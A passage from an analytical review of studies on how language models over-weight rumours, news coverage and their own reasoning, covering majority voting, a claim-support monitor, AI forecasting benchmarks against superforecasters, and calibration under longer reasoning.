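Hu and colleagues tried using a majority vote among the five attempts to catch individual mistakes, but the vote still accepted 59.6–75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family.

Voting corrects errors only when the voters are usually right. If every attempt had an independent 70% chance of accepting each rumour, a majority of five would accept 84% of them, which is worse than a single attempt. If the five attempts always agreed, the vote would accept exactly 70%. The actual results are close to the rates for single attempts, which suggests that copies of a model mostly accept the same rumours. All five read the same feed and draw inferences in the same way, so they do not meet the independence condition for agreeing witnesses, and a unanimous vote is hardly better evidence than one verdict.

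The DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters then acted as judge, with access to the feed and all five reports, including their reasoning and stated confidence. It accepted 57.7–69.5% of the rumours, compared with 76.8% when it was one of the readers. A model that had accepted fewer rumours as a reader might have been a better judge, but the study does not test one.

The judge may also have gained little from reading the reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared how often models' actions worked with how often their explanations matched the measured results. In compiler optimization, where a model can observe little of what determines speed, the actions succeeded more often than the explanations did, by 31 percentage points. In tuning the settings of a learning algorithm, where a model can observe more, the explanations did better by 30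 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks, so their coherence could not have shown a reader which ones to trust. The evidence comes from only two technical tasks, but a judge who reads five fluent reports faces the same difficulty.

Hu and colleagues suggest that when one system passes a summary to another, it should record which links came from the sources and which a model added. Later readers could then recognize when a link repeated five times came from a single guess.

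### Influence on belief and real support

If a few posts account for most of a rumour's persuasive effect, a detector could perhaps look for them. Hu and colleagues measured how much each post, shown alone, raised or lowered a model's belief in the rumour. They then took the full feed and deleted the post that had raised belief the most. Across six small models, this changed the verdict from true to false for 15.5% of the feeds on average, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. Adding the same posts to ordinary news feeds did not consistently raise belief, so their influence depended on the story around them.

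The posts in arranged feeds also varied more in their individual effects on belief than the posts in ordinary feeds did. When one feed of each kind was picked at random, the arranged feed had the larger spread about 72% of the time. This difference looks like a starting point for detecting misleading narratives.

In the study's most important control, Hu and colleagues built small artificial worlds in which they knew every fact and could check whether a set of statements established a conclusion. For example, if one statement puts event A before B and another puts B before C, then A came before C. If the statements say only that A came before both B and C, the order of B and C remains open. A narrative that claims B came before C is then unsupported, like the story about Merabet.

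The same writing procedure produced some narratives that established their conclusions and some that did not. Three models read both kinds. If a large spread indicated deception, the misleading narratives should have had the larger spread. The supported narrative had the larger spread in 72% of pairs in one model, 59% in the second and 49%, about chance, in the third. A cut-off that flagged only 10% of short, plain lists of facts flagged 73–100% of the misleading narratives and 81–100% of the supported ones.

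A post can change a reader's mind because it is decisive evidence or because it prompts a guess, and the size of the change looks much the same either way. Similarly, the deletion experiment shows which posts matter to the model but not whether its inference is sound, because a sound argument would also fail without its best evidence.

### A monitor that checks for support

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose a monitor that examines the posts rather than the reader's reaction to them. It uses a language model to sort each post by its relation to the claim. A post *establishes* the claim if the claim must be true whenever the post is accurate. It *suggests* the claim if it makes the claim plausible but something more would have to be true for the claim to follow. Other posts undermine the claim or are irrelevant to it. If the claim is that an airport has closed, posts about delayed flights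 and stranded passengers suggest it, while a post quoting the official closure notice establishes it.

The monitor then calculates how strongly a feed of *n* posts promotes the claim:

$$\text{promotion} = \frac{\text{establishing} + \text{suggesting} - \text{undermining}}{n/2 \text{, rounded up}}$$

The monitor treats scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1. It issues a warning if the score is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. For example, if four posts in a feed of seven suggest the claim, one undermines it and two are irrelevant, the score is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75, so the monitor issues a warning.

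The warning tells the reading model that the posts are consistent with the claim but do not establish it, and that it should answer "uncertain" when a claim has only this kind of support. Hu and colleagues tested four models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, arranging the feeds the same way for both. They counted an answer as correct if the model accepted a true claim or answered "false" or "uncertain" to a rumour. With the warning, accuracy rose by 11.2–29.0 percentage points on feeds with real names and by 5.6–13.7 points on rewritten feeds with fictional names.

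These gains are less impressive than they look. Rumours made up 158 of the 238 claims, so a model that accepted none of the claims would score 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3–76.8% on the fictional versions and lower on the real ones. The models also received a new answer option, "uncertain", and advice on when to use it, so part of the improvement may come from general caution. A fairer comparison would give the models the new option without the monitor.

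The monitor has trouble recognizing true claims. It found a post that established the claim in only 38.8% of the true-claim feeds, compared with 6.3% of the rumour feeds, so it could have warned against most true claims. Some of those warnings may have been right, because a claim can be true even if a particular feed does not establish it. The scoring counts a cautious answer in such a case as a mistake because it rewards models for matching the truth, whereas the monitor checks whether the feed supports the claim.

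A more basic limitation is that the monitor checks only whether a single post establishes a claim, not whether several establish it together. Two altitude readings taken a minute apart can show that an aircraft was descending rapidly, but the monitor would class both as merely suggestive because neither shows this alone. It would do the same with the statements that put A before B and B before C. The rule is reasonable for the roughly three-quarters of rumours that concerned a single fact, such as a number or a name, but it would be a bad rule for a jury, which usually has to combine evidence. Hu and colleagues propose a fuller version that would list the premises a conclusion needs, trace each to a post and check the steps between them.

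### Noticing when a story does not fit

A model that adds links too freely might still be a useful critic if it could spot the opposite fault, a story that contradicts itself. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 25 pairs of short stories, most from research on human readers. The stories in each pair were almost identical, but in one of them an earlier passage contradicted a later sentence. For example, Mary is a strict vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger.

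A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity just after the contradictory sentence correctly identified which version of the story they had been given 80–96% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 60–82% by the end of the story. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that this signal may partly reflect surprise, since a contradiction is also unexpected.

The models' answers separated the sound stories from the contradictory ones much less clearly. On a coherence scale from 1 to 7, one Qwen model gave the sound versions an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. The best of the six models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gave them 6.47 and 4.61, so even its average for stories with a plain contradiction was above the scale's midpoint of 4. One of the two reasoning models separated the versions by just over a point, and the other by much less. In their chains of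 thought, they sometimes criticised harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

The models were also better at noticing events that clashed with a setting, such as wearing faded jeans at a formal restaurant, than behaviour that clashed with a character. Human readers took about the same time to read both kinds of sentence. The models may have been relying more on what usually happens in restaurants than on what the story had said about Mary. The study used few stories and tested no leading commercial model, so it cannot show that current systems share the weakness. A model that does have it may describe an account as coherent even when the account contains a contradiction.

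### Turning down the storytelling

If models have internal mechanisms for stories, suppressing those mechanisms might stop the models from inventing links. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) searched three small models for patterns of internal activity that grew stronger as a text became more like a story, with characters, a sequence of events and a world to imagine. They then suppressed those patterns in two of the models and compared the results with suppressing the same number of random patterns.

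The patterns did affect storytelling. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, one model normally wrote about swerving to avoid a car and hitting a pothole. After Liu and colleagues suppressed the patterns linked to characters, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience". The two models also became worse at choosing the right ending for a short English story. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 and 6.4 percentage points more than with random suppression. Their answers to elementary science questions did not worsen in the same way.

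Suppression had mixed effects on false statements. On a test that pits true answers against popular misconceptions, the models improved by 2.8 and 2.5 points, as expected if storytelling helps to produce falsehoods. On a second test, of whether a reply sticks to the information supplied, one model got worse by 2.0 points and the other showed no reliable change. Neither model changed reliably on a third test, of whether a reply can be traced to its source. Suppression thus brought no benefit on the two tests closest to the problem with the rumours, where the models added something that the posts did not contain.

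All three tests measure which of several fixed answers a model assigns higher probability to, and a model that writes freely may behave differently. The patterns also vary with how much a text resembles a story, which differs from how well its parts fit together. Even a plain list of times and places can lead to a false inference about who died first.

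## Forecasts made from news reports

A forecasting question has a deadline and an outcome, whereas many rumours are never clearly confirmed or refuted. Forecasts therefore test directly whether a model gives news coverage too much weight relative to the base rate. A single outcome proves little, but if a model's forecasts average 50% over hundreds of questions and only 15% of the events happen, the model is overestimating how likely they are.

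Most forecasting systems that use news work in five steps. Given a question such as whether a chief executive will resign this year, a language model writes search queries, and a search engine returns articles published before the forecast date. The model rates the articles for relevance, discards the less relevant ones, and summarizes the rest. It then reasons from the summaries to a probability. Because the probability varies between attempts, the system repeats the reasoning several times and combines the results, often by taking the median.

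None of these steps requires a base rate, and the search may bias the forecast away from it. The search finds articles about a possible resignation, but newspapers seldom report that a chief executive is staying in the job. A forecast based on five articles about angry investors still has to account for how often chief executives keep their jobs in that situation.

### More articles, higher forecasts

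In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran this pipeline on 500 questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. The questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the answer to 15% of them was yes. For each forecast, the models could search only the news articles that a web crawler had collected in the previous 60 days, out of 17.4 million in total. The models were versions of Qwen and Hermes with 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models.

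Answering 0.15 every time would have given a Brier score of 0.127. Qwen scored 0.159 without news and 0.250 with it, the same score as always answering 0.5.

Splitting the Brier score into two parts shows where the damage came from. If *p* is a forecast, *y* is the outcome (0 or 1) and a bar marks an average, then

$$\text{Brier score} = (\bar p - \bar y)^2 + \text{variance of } (p - y)$$

The squared term is the penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. Applying the formula to Lu and Zhang's results gives:

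| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Penalty for the average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.127 |
| Qwen, news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, news and base-rate prompt | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.126 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.073 | 0.119 |
| Hermes, news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.109 | 0.117 |

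Over nine-tenths of the harm that news did to Qwen's score came from the rise in its average forecast. With news, both models overrated the likelihood of events in general, but they ranked the questions slightly better. For a random pair of questions, one that ended in yes and one that ended in no, the chance that Qwen gave the higher forecast to the one that ended in yes rose from 0.71 to 0.72 with news. For Hermes, it rose from 0.72 to 0.75.

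Nobody could have known in advance that exactly 15% of the answers would be yes, but a person who guessed 0.30 every time would still have scored 0.15, which is better than Qwen did with or without news. Market prices at the time scored 0.074, so much better forecasts were possible.

The forecasts also rose with the number of articles, averaging 0.20 on questions for which the filter kept no articles and 0.46 on questions with three to five. These were different questions, however, and events that attract more coverage may in fact be more likely to happen. In a controlled test, Lu and Zhang added five invented articles to every question, each giving equal weight to both sides. The average forecast rose by 0.03 to 0.07, depending on the model and prompt, and the Brier scores got worse.

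Even that rise was partly reasonable. One question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025. The "neutral" article reported subpoenas and a shortfall of nearly $1 billion in the company's reserves. A reader who believed it would have had good reason to think insolvency more likely. Balanced coverage of an unlikely event can be evidence that the event will happen.

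Some of the overrating seems to come from reading the articles together. When Qwen made a separate forecast from each article and another from no article, the median scored 0.222, better than the 0.250 it scored when it read the articles together. Articles that Lu and Zhang invented to favour one answer shifted forecasts much further than the balanced ones did, regardless of which publisher was named.

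The base-rate prompt told Qwen that most such questions end in no, that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen, and that it should weigh base rates heavily. Qwen's score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, but the model also used a stricter filter, which kept at most five articles instead of ten, and this could have helped. Being told that most answers were no could have helped too. Even so, Qwen did worse than it had without any news.

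### Rumours and recent headlines

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) looked at how news changes a model's reasoning. They asked four larger models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without ten news snippets per question.

One question was whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with 0.85 confidence. After reading headlines from April and May suggesting this was likely, it answered yes with 0.65 confidence. The tariffs did not rise that far by the deadline. Karkar and Chopra call this rumour overweighting, because the headlines were about a possible increase and the question was about tariffs in force. A base rate for this question would be how often governments carry out such threats within two months.

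They illustrate recency bias with a question about whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. A model put the probability at 0.34 without news and at 0.54 after reading about record highs, and the index fell short. This example is weaker because the forecast moved by only 0.20, and a wrong answer on a nearly even bet is little evidence of bad reasoning.

The examples show how news can mislead a model. To show how often it does, the table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models. Each topic had 25 questions.

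| Topic | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All questions | 64% | 62% |

News made almost no difference to accuracy overall. GPT-5 was the only model that improved, getting five more of the 150 questions right. With so few questions, the differences between topics could easily be due to chance.

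The study's Brier scores are less trustworthy than these percentages. GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time on geopolitics, so if its probabilities matched its answers, its score could be no worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Karkar and Chopra report 0.40. They may have treated some models' confidence in "no" as the probability of "yes".

### When past frequencies are enough

Some questions hardly need news. To forecast whether an exchange rate will be higher in 30 days, for example, a forecaster can count how often it has risen over 30 days in the past. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compares this approach with imitations of more elaborate ones on 16 sets of ForecastBench questions from 2025.

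| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| A rule that picks a method for each question | 0.1839 |
| Past frequencies | 0.1841 |
| Search and weighing of evidence | 0.1848 |
| Five agents and a supervisor | 0.2054 |

The rule for picking a method considers, for example, how much relevant history exists and whether a market price is available. The rule's advantage over past frequencies was too small to distinguish from chance. The best method depended on the source of the question. In one of the sets, past frequencies did better than the five agents on counts of violent conflict (0.111 against 0.154; lower scores are better), while the agents did better on questions from the prediction market Polymarket (0.017 against 0.021), where they could use the market's price.

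All these methods used fixed formulas in place of the language models and searched only stored benchmark data. The results are therefore evidence about which information is useful for which question, but they do not show that a real model would do worse by reasoning more.

### Newer models and news

More recent models have forecast better after reading the news. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight of them on 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. The models could search an archive and the web only for pages published before that date, and the researchers blocked prediction-market sites.

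All eight models improved. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score fell from 0.209 to 0.173, and Kimi K3's fell from 0.236 to 0.183. The weakest model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen, improved only from 0.247 to 0.233 and was the only one whose calibration got worse. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the average gain. Since it held only pages captured before 1 July, leaked outcomes cannot explain most of the improvement.

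These results and Lu and Zhang's are consistent with weak models treating almost any coverage of an event as a reason to expect it, and strong models being better at judging what the coverage implies. But the questions also differed, and raising forecasts in general hurts accuracy most when few answers are yes, as in Lu and Zhang's set.

With search, the models went from doing better than a constant forecast of 0.5 to doing worse on 11 questions, and from worse to better on 41. On another 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, their average score was worse than a constant 0.5 both with and without search. This does not necessarily mean they forecast badly, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave one side a 75% chance on every question would do worse than 0.5 on a quarter of them.

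The records of the models' research are better evidence of mistakes. In one case, several models made a mistake similar to the tariff error by trusting a specific launch date relayed on social media over a newer official statement. In another, published forecasts all overestimated a film's opening, and the models treated the few dissenting views as remote possibilities. Agreement among those forecasts was weak evidence if they relied on the same information. Search also helped little or made forecasts worse on geopolitics, where much of the coverage was commentary and competing predictions.

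### Have models caught up with superforecasters?

If the best AI systems habitually gave news too much weight, they should lose to people who do not. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

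Half of ForecastBench's questions are about data series such as share prices, for which a computer can easily calculate past frequencies. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also scored higher than the superforecasters on these market questions, which no AI system had done before. It follows nearly the same five steps as Lu and Zhang's pipeline, but several models make the forecasts and another analyses their reasoning.

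Two forecasters can be "indistinguishable" in a test of equal accuracy even if one is slightly better. For Cassi's system, the test gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so a difference as large as the observed one would be common if the two were equally good. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the *p*-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they usually rely heavily on discussion and updating. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their forecasts with those of newer systems, and it says this adjustment grows less reliable over time.

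A reader commenting on an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *how well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint. The benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. This is a fair defence of single models, but a weaker one of Cassi's system, which already combines several.

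Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. ForecastBench can give forecasters a recent market price along with the question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A market price reflects many traders' judgments about both the base rate and the news, so a model that repeats the price can score well without weighing either.

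Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well such a copier would do. The scale is the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 0.5 scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. In August 2026 the scores on market questions were:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
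| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models were barely better than always forecasting 0.5. When they could see the price, they did worse on average than if they had copied it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they could see. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

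The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their reasons, so the price was not an unfair advantage over people. A forecast close to the price does not prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often agree with the market. Copying alone also cannot explain Cassi's score, which is well above the copier's. But Cassi's system and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the one-point gap between them means little.

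### Newer contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids several of these problems. Each season, professional forecasters answer some of the same new questions as the bots, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus mainly compares the combined forecast of a team of ten bots with that of a team of ten professionals. A score below 0 means the bots did worse. They scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score.

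In the latest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the bots scored −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual professionals are still hard to beat, but less so than in spring, when nine of the ten scored higher than every bot. In summer, only four did.

In September an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of an AI win at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The contest has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a good deal.

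In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions a year earlier but are now close. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the Metaculus team scores also support this view. By summer 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on ordinary, fairly short-term questions.

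### Where the weighting comes from

An accurate system may weigh base rates well on its own, or it may get that weighting from a market, from its designers or from combining many forecasts.

Reliance on markets partly explains how well some AI systems forecast. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. Its explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when markets swung sharply towards expecting the central bank to stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and proved right. A system that followed the market would have overreacted too. However, this is a single case, and Good Judgment has an interest in choosing it.

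Better evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' tests that blocked prediction-market sites. Without search, every model did worse than the market on 54 questions also on Polymarket. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the Brier Index. News articles sometimes quote betting odds, and 54 questions are too few to separate the models from the market. Even so, strong models seem able to roughly match the market's accuracy without looking up its price.

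Some of the weight that bots give to the status quo comes from their designers' instructions. In its standard prompt, Metaculus asks its own bots for the outcome if nothing changes, then adds that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". For many questions, that advice substitutes for a base rate. A bot that follows it well can apply the rule competently, but its success does not show that the model would have come up with the rule unprompted.

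Combining forecasts helps only within limits. In the spring contest, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Like the majority votes on rumours, a median keeps the errors that most of the forecasts share. The small Qwen model's forecasts were medians of five attempts, yet they averaged 49% when only 15% of the events happened.

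The best systems can also do more than follow the status quo when reasoning about a story. Astral Codex Ten asked one for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds and similar infections by 2040, the goal of a new philanthropic project. The system reasoned that success would require researchers to find treatments that work, get them approved in time and persuade people to use them, and it estimated a 7% chance. Another AI system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody will know the outcome for years, but this reasoning is the reverse of the mistake in the Linda problem, because each added requirement lowered the estimate.

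Results on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock-market crash. A forecaster can easily confuse the chance of a crash *given* a victory with the chance that both happen, as the forecasters in Istanbul may have done with the invasion of Poland.

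Forecasters can also be too cautious. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, that year. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that AI is a special case, and a forecaster should expect about one in twenty such predictions to be wrong. But if the pattern is real, these forecasters have been relying on past rates of progress after the pace had changed, which is the opposite error to that of the small models that gave news reports too much weight.

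## Explaining an answer and growing more confident in it

Many forecasting systems write out their reasons before giving a probability, as reasoning models do before answering almost any question. Experiments on people suggest this is risky, because explaining why something might happen can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence.

### Explaining events that never happened

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. In one experiment, participants believed the event had happened and learned only after explaining it that the researchers had made it up. In another, they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. In both experiments, people who had explained an event rated it as more likely than people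 who had not. The researchers had chosen which event each person explained, so being asked about a suicide gave no information about what had happened to the patient.

Imagining an outcome can be enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In the results he published in 1978, each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did, though neither had learned anything new about the race.

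The effect can also persist after the evidence is discredited. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross showed people the records of two firefighters. Some participants saw records suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, and others saw records suggesting that they make worse ones. The researchers then revealed that both records were fictitious. Participants continued to believe in the link, especially if they had written an explanation of it.

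These participants have a partial defence. Someone who reasons that a firefighter must act boldly has found a reason that does not depend on the two records, and it may be a good one. But the other group found equally good reasons for a firefighter to be cautious. A reason that comes easily is weak evidence if a reason for the opposite would have come just as easily, and people who explain only one side never find out whether the other is as easy to explain.

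The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a common cause for these effects in 1991. To explain or imagine an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while. This changes how they see the problem, interpret the evidence and look for further information, and the changes persist when the person later estimates the outcome's probability. On this account, any task that makes people assume a hypothesis should raise their confidence in it, unless they also consider the opposite.

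Someone who assumes an outcome can easily mistake a high likelihood for a high posterior probability. For example, they might see how well a case history would fit a later suicide and forget how rare suicide is.

### Several futures, each too probable

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem among experts. In exercises described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and Japan. Each country's possible futures were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to no more than one. After the experts had broken the futures down into detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave added up to more than one.

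Among the forecasters Tetlock studied, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, usually predicted more accurately than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. But foxes could also imagine more ways for events to unfold, and they were more prone to giving too many of them too much weight.

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how such totals arise. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a support *s*, the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind, and the judged probability of A against its alternative B is

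$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

A broad description usually has less support than the total of the specific possibilities it covers, because people do not think of them all. Suppose that an expert considers four futures for Canada, comparing each in turn with "anything else", and that "anything else" gets only 60% of the support its parts would get if someone spelled them out. (The numbers are invented.)

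| Future | Support | Support for "anything else" | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together unchanged | 4 | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.53 |
| Canada stays together after reforms | 3 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | 0.42 |
| Quebec leaves by agreement | 2 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | 0.29 |
| Quebec leaves after a crisis | 1 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 | 0.16 |

The probabilities add up to 1.4. If the same expert judged only whether Quebec would stay or leave, both descriptions would be broad. With the same 60% discount, their supports would be 4.2 and 1.8, giving probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. Spelling out two ways of leaving raises the judged chance of leaving from 0.3 to 0.45. A vivid scenario can raise it further by adding support for the future it describes.

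A total of 1.4 is certainly a mistake, but it does not show which estimates are too high. An expert who had never considered a negotiated departure may have been closer to the truth at 0.45 than at 0.3. Scenarios are useful for finding neglected possibilities, as long as the expert then lowers the estimates for the others.

### Longer reasoning, higher confidence

A language model's chain of thought may have the same effect if it gives reasons for an answer without testing it. Several studies have looked for this effect by increasing a model's reasoning budget, the limit on how much text it can write before answering.

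*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models could guess scientists' confidence in 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's scientists had labelled their confidence in each statement, from low to very high. With the labels converted to numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% on average without reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about possible causes of cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

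These numbers measure the model's guess about the scientists' confidence, not its confidence in its own answer. A model could have very low confidence in its guess and still answer "high". The result does resemble Koehler's account, because the model reasoned about a claim and then overestimated how well established it was. But accuracy did not fall steadily as the budget grew. On the climate statements, it rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, dropped to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget, 24,576 tokens.

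Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models how confident they were in their own answers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three depths of reasoning on five sets of questions. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, calculated across groups of answers with similar confidence. On the whole, deeper reasoning improved accuracy and calibration. On difficult science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%.

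The exception was SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where deeper reasoning raised accuracy slightly and calibration error much more. Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning depth. Calibration error on these rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers with more reasoning.

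That second result is weaker evidence of a fault than it sounds. Suppose more thought raises both a person's accuracy and their confidence in every answer from 70% to 80%. They are perfectly calibrated both times, but they have also become more confident in the 20% of answers they still get wrong. Anyone who becomes more confident for good reasons will become more confident in some errors. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of a fault because confidence increased without a matching increase in accuracy.

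Other evidence points to factual recall as the weak spot. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions and told most of them to answer only when sure. Longer reasoning seldom made the models more accurate, but it often led them to attempt more questions. The share of SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong rose by 25 percentage points between low and high effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

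In one case, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned sources it could not consult, such as the researcher's CV, and ended up "fairly sure". Much like the explainers in the 1980 study, the model produced the supporting details itself.

Zhao and colleagues see confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers appearing proportionally earlier in the reasoning chain at higher effort. They first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But high-effort chains were over eight times as long on average, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more reasoning than at low effort. The model also seems to have written more about the wrong answer after finding it.

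By contrast, two of the 14 models, Grok-3 mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, made fewer errors with more reasoning, mostly because they declined to answer more often.

### If the first guess never changes

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers a theory of why a language model's confidence might increase more than its accuracy as it reasons. In this theory, the model begins its chain of thought by settling on a hypothesis. Each later step depends on the text so far, so it is more likely to agree with the hypothesis than to contradict it. The model bases its confidence on how consistent the chain is, so its confidence rises as the chain gets longer and contains more agreement. But a longer chain doesn't make the answer more accurate, because the answer is right only if the first hypothesis was.

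If *q* is the share of first hypotheses that are right and *c*(*B*) is the average confidence after *B* steps, then

$$\text{overconfidence}(B) = c(B) - q$$

If an answer has a 0.6 probability of being correct, a rise in confidence from 0.70 to 0.95 would increase overconfidence from 0.10 to 0.35. The later steps of the explanation depend on the first, so they add no independent evidence for the answer.

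The conclusion follows if later steps never revise the first hypothesis, but Hiremath and Hiremath's data contradict that assumption. They gave a small Llama model 47 trick questions and asked it for four different amounts of reasoning. Average confidence in the table is the sum of their reported accuracy and overconfidence.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported calibration error |
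|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Accuracy rose by 28 percentage points across the rows, whereas it would have stayed the same if the first guess never changed. Overconfidence fell by half. Confidence started so high that it had almost no room to grow. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis, and that this partly explains the rise in accuracy.

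The last column, on which they base their main finding, cannot be right. Calibration error averages the size of the gap in each group of answers, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel, as they can in the overall difference between confidence and accuracy. If group *m* contains *n*ₘ of the *N* answers,

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|\text{accuracy} - \text{confidence}\bigr|$$

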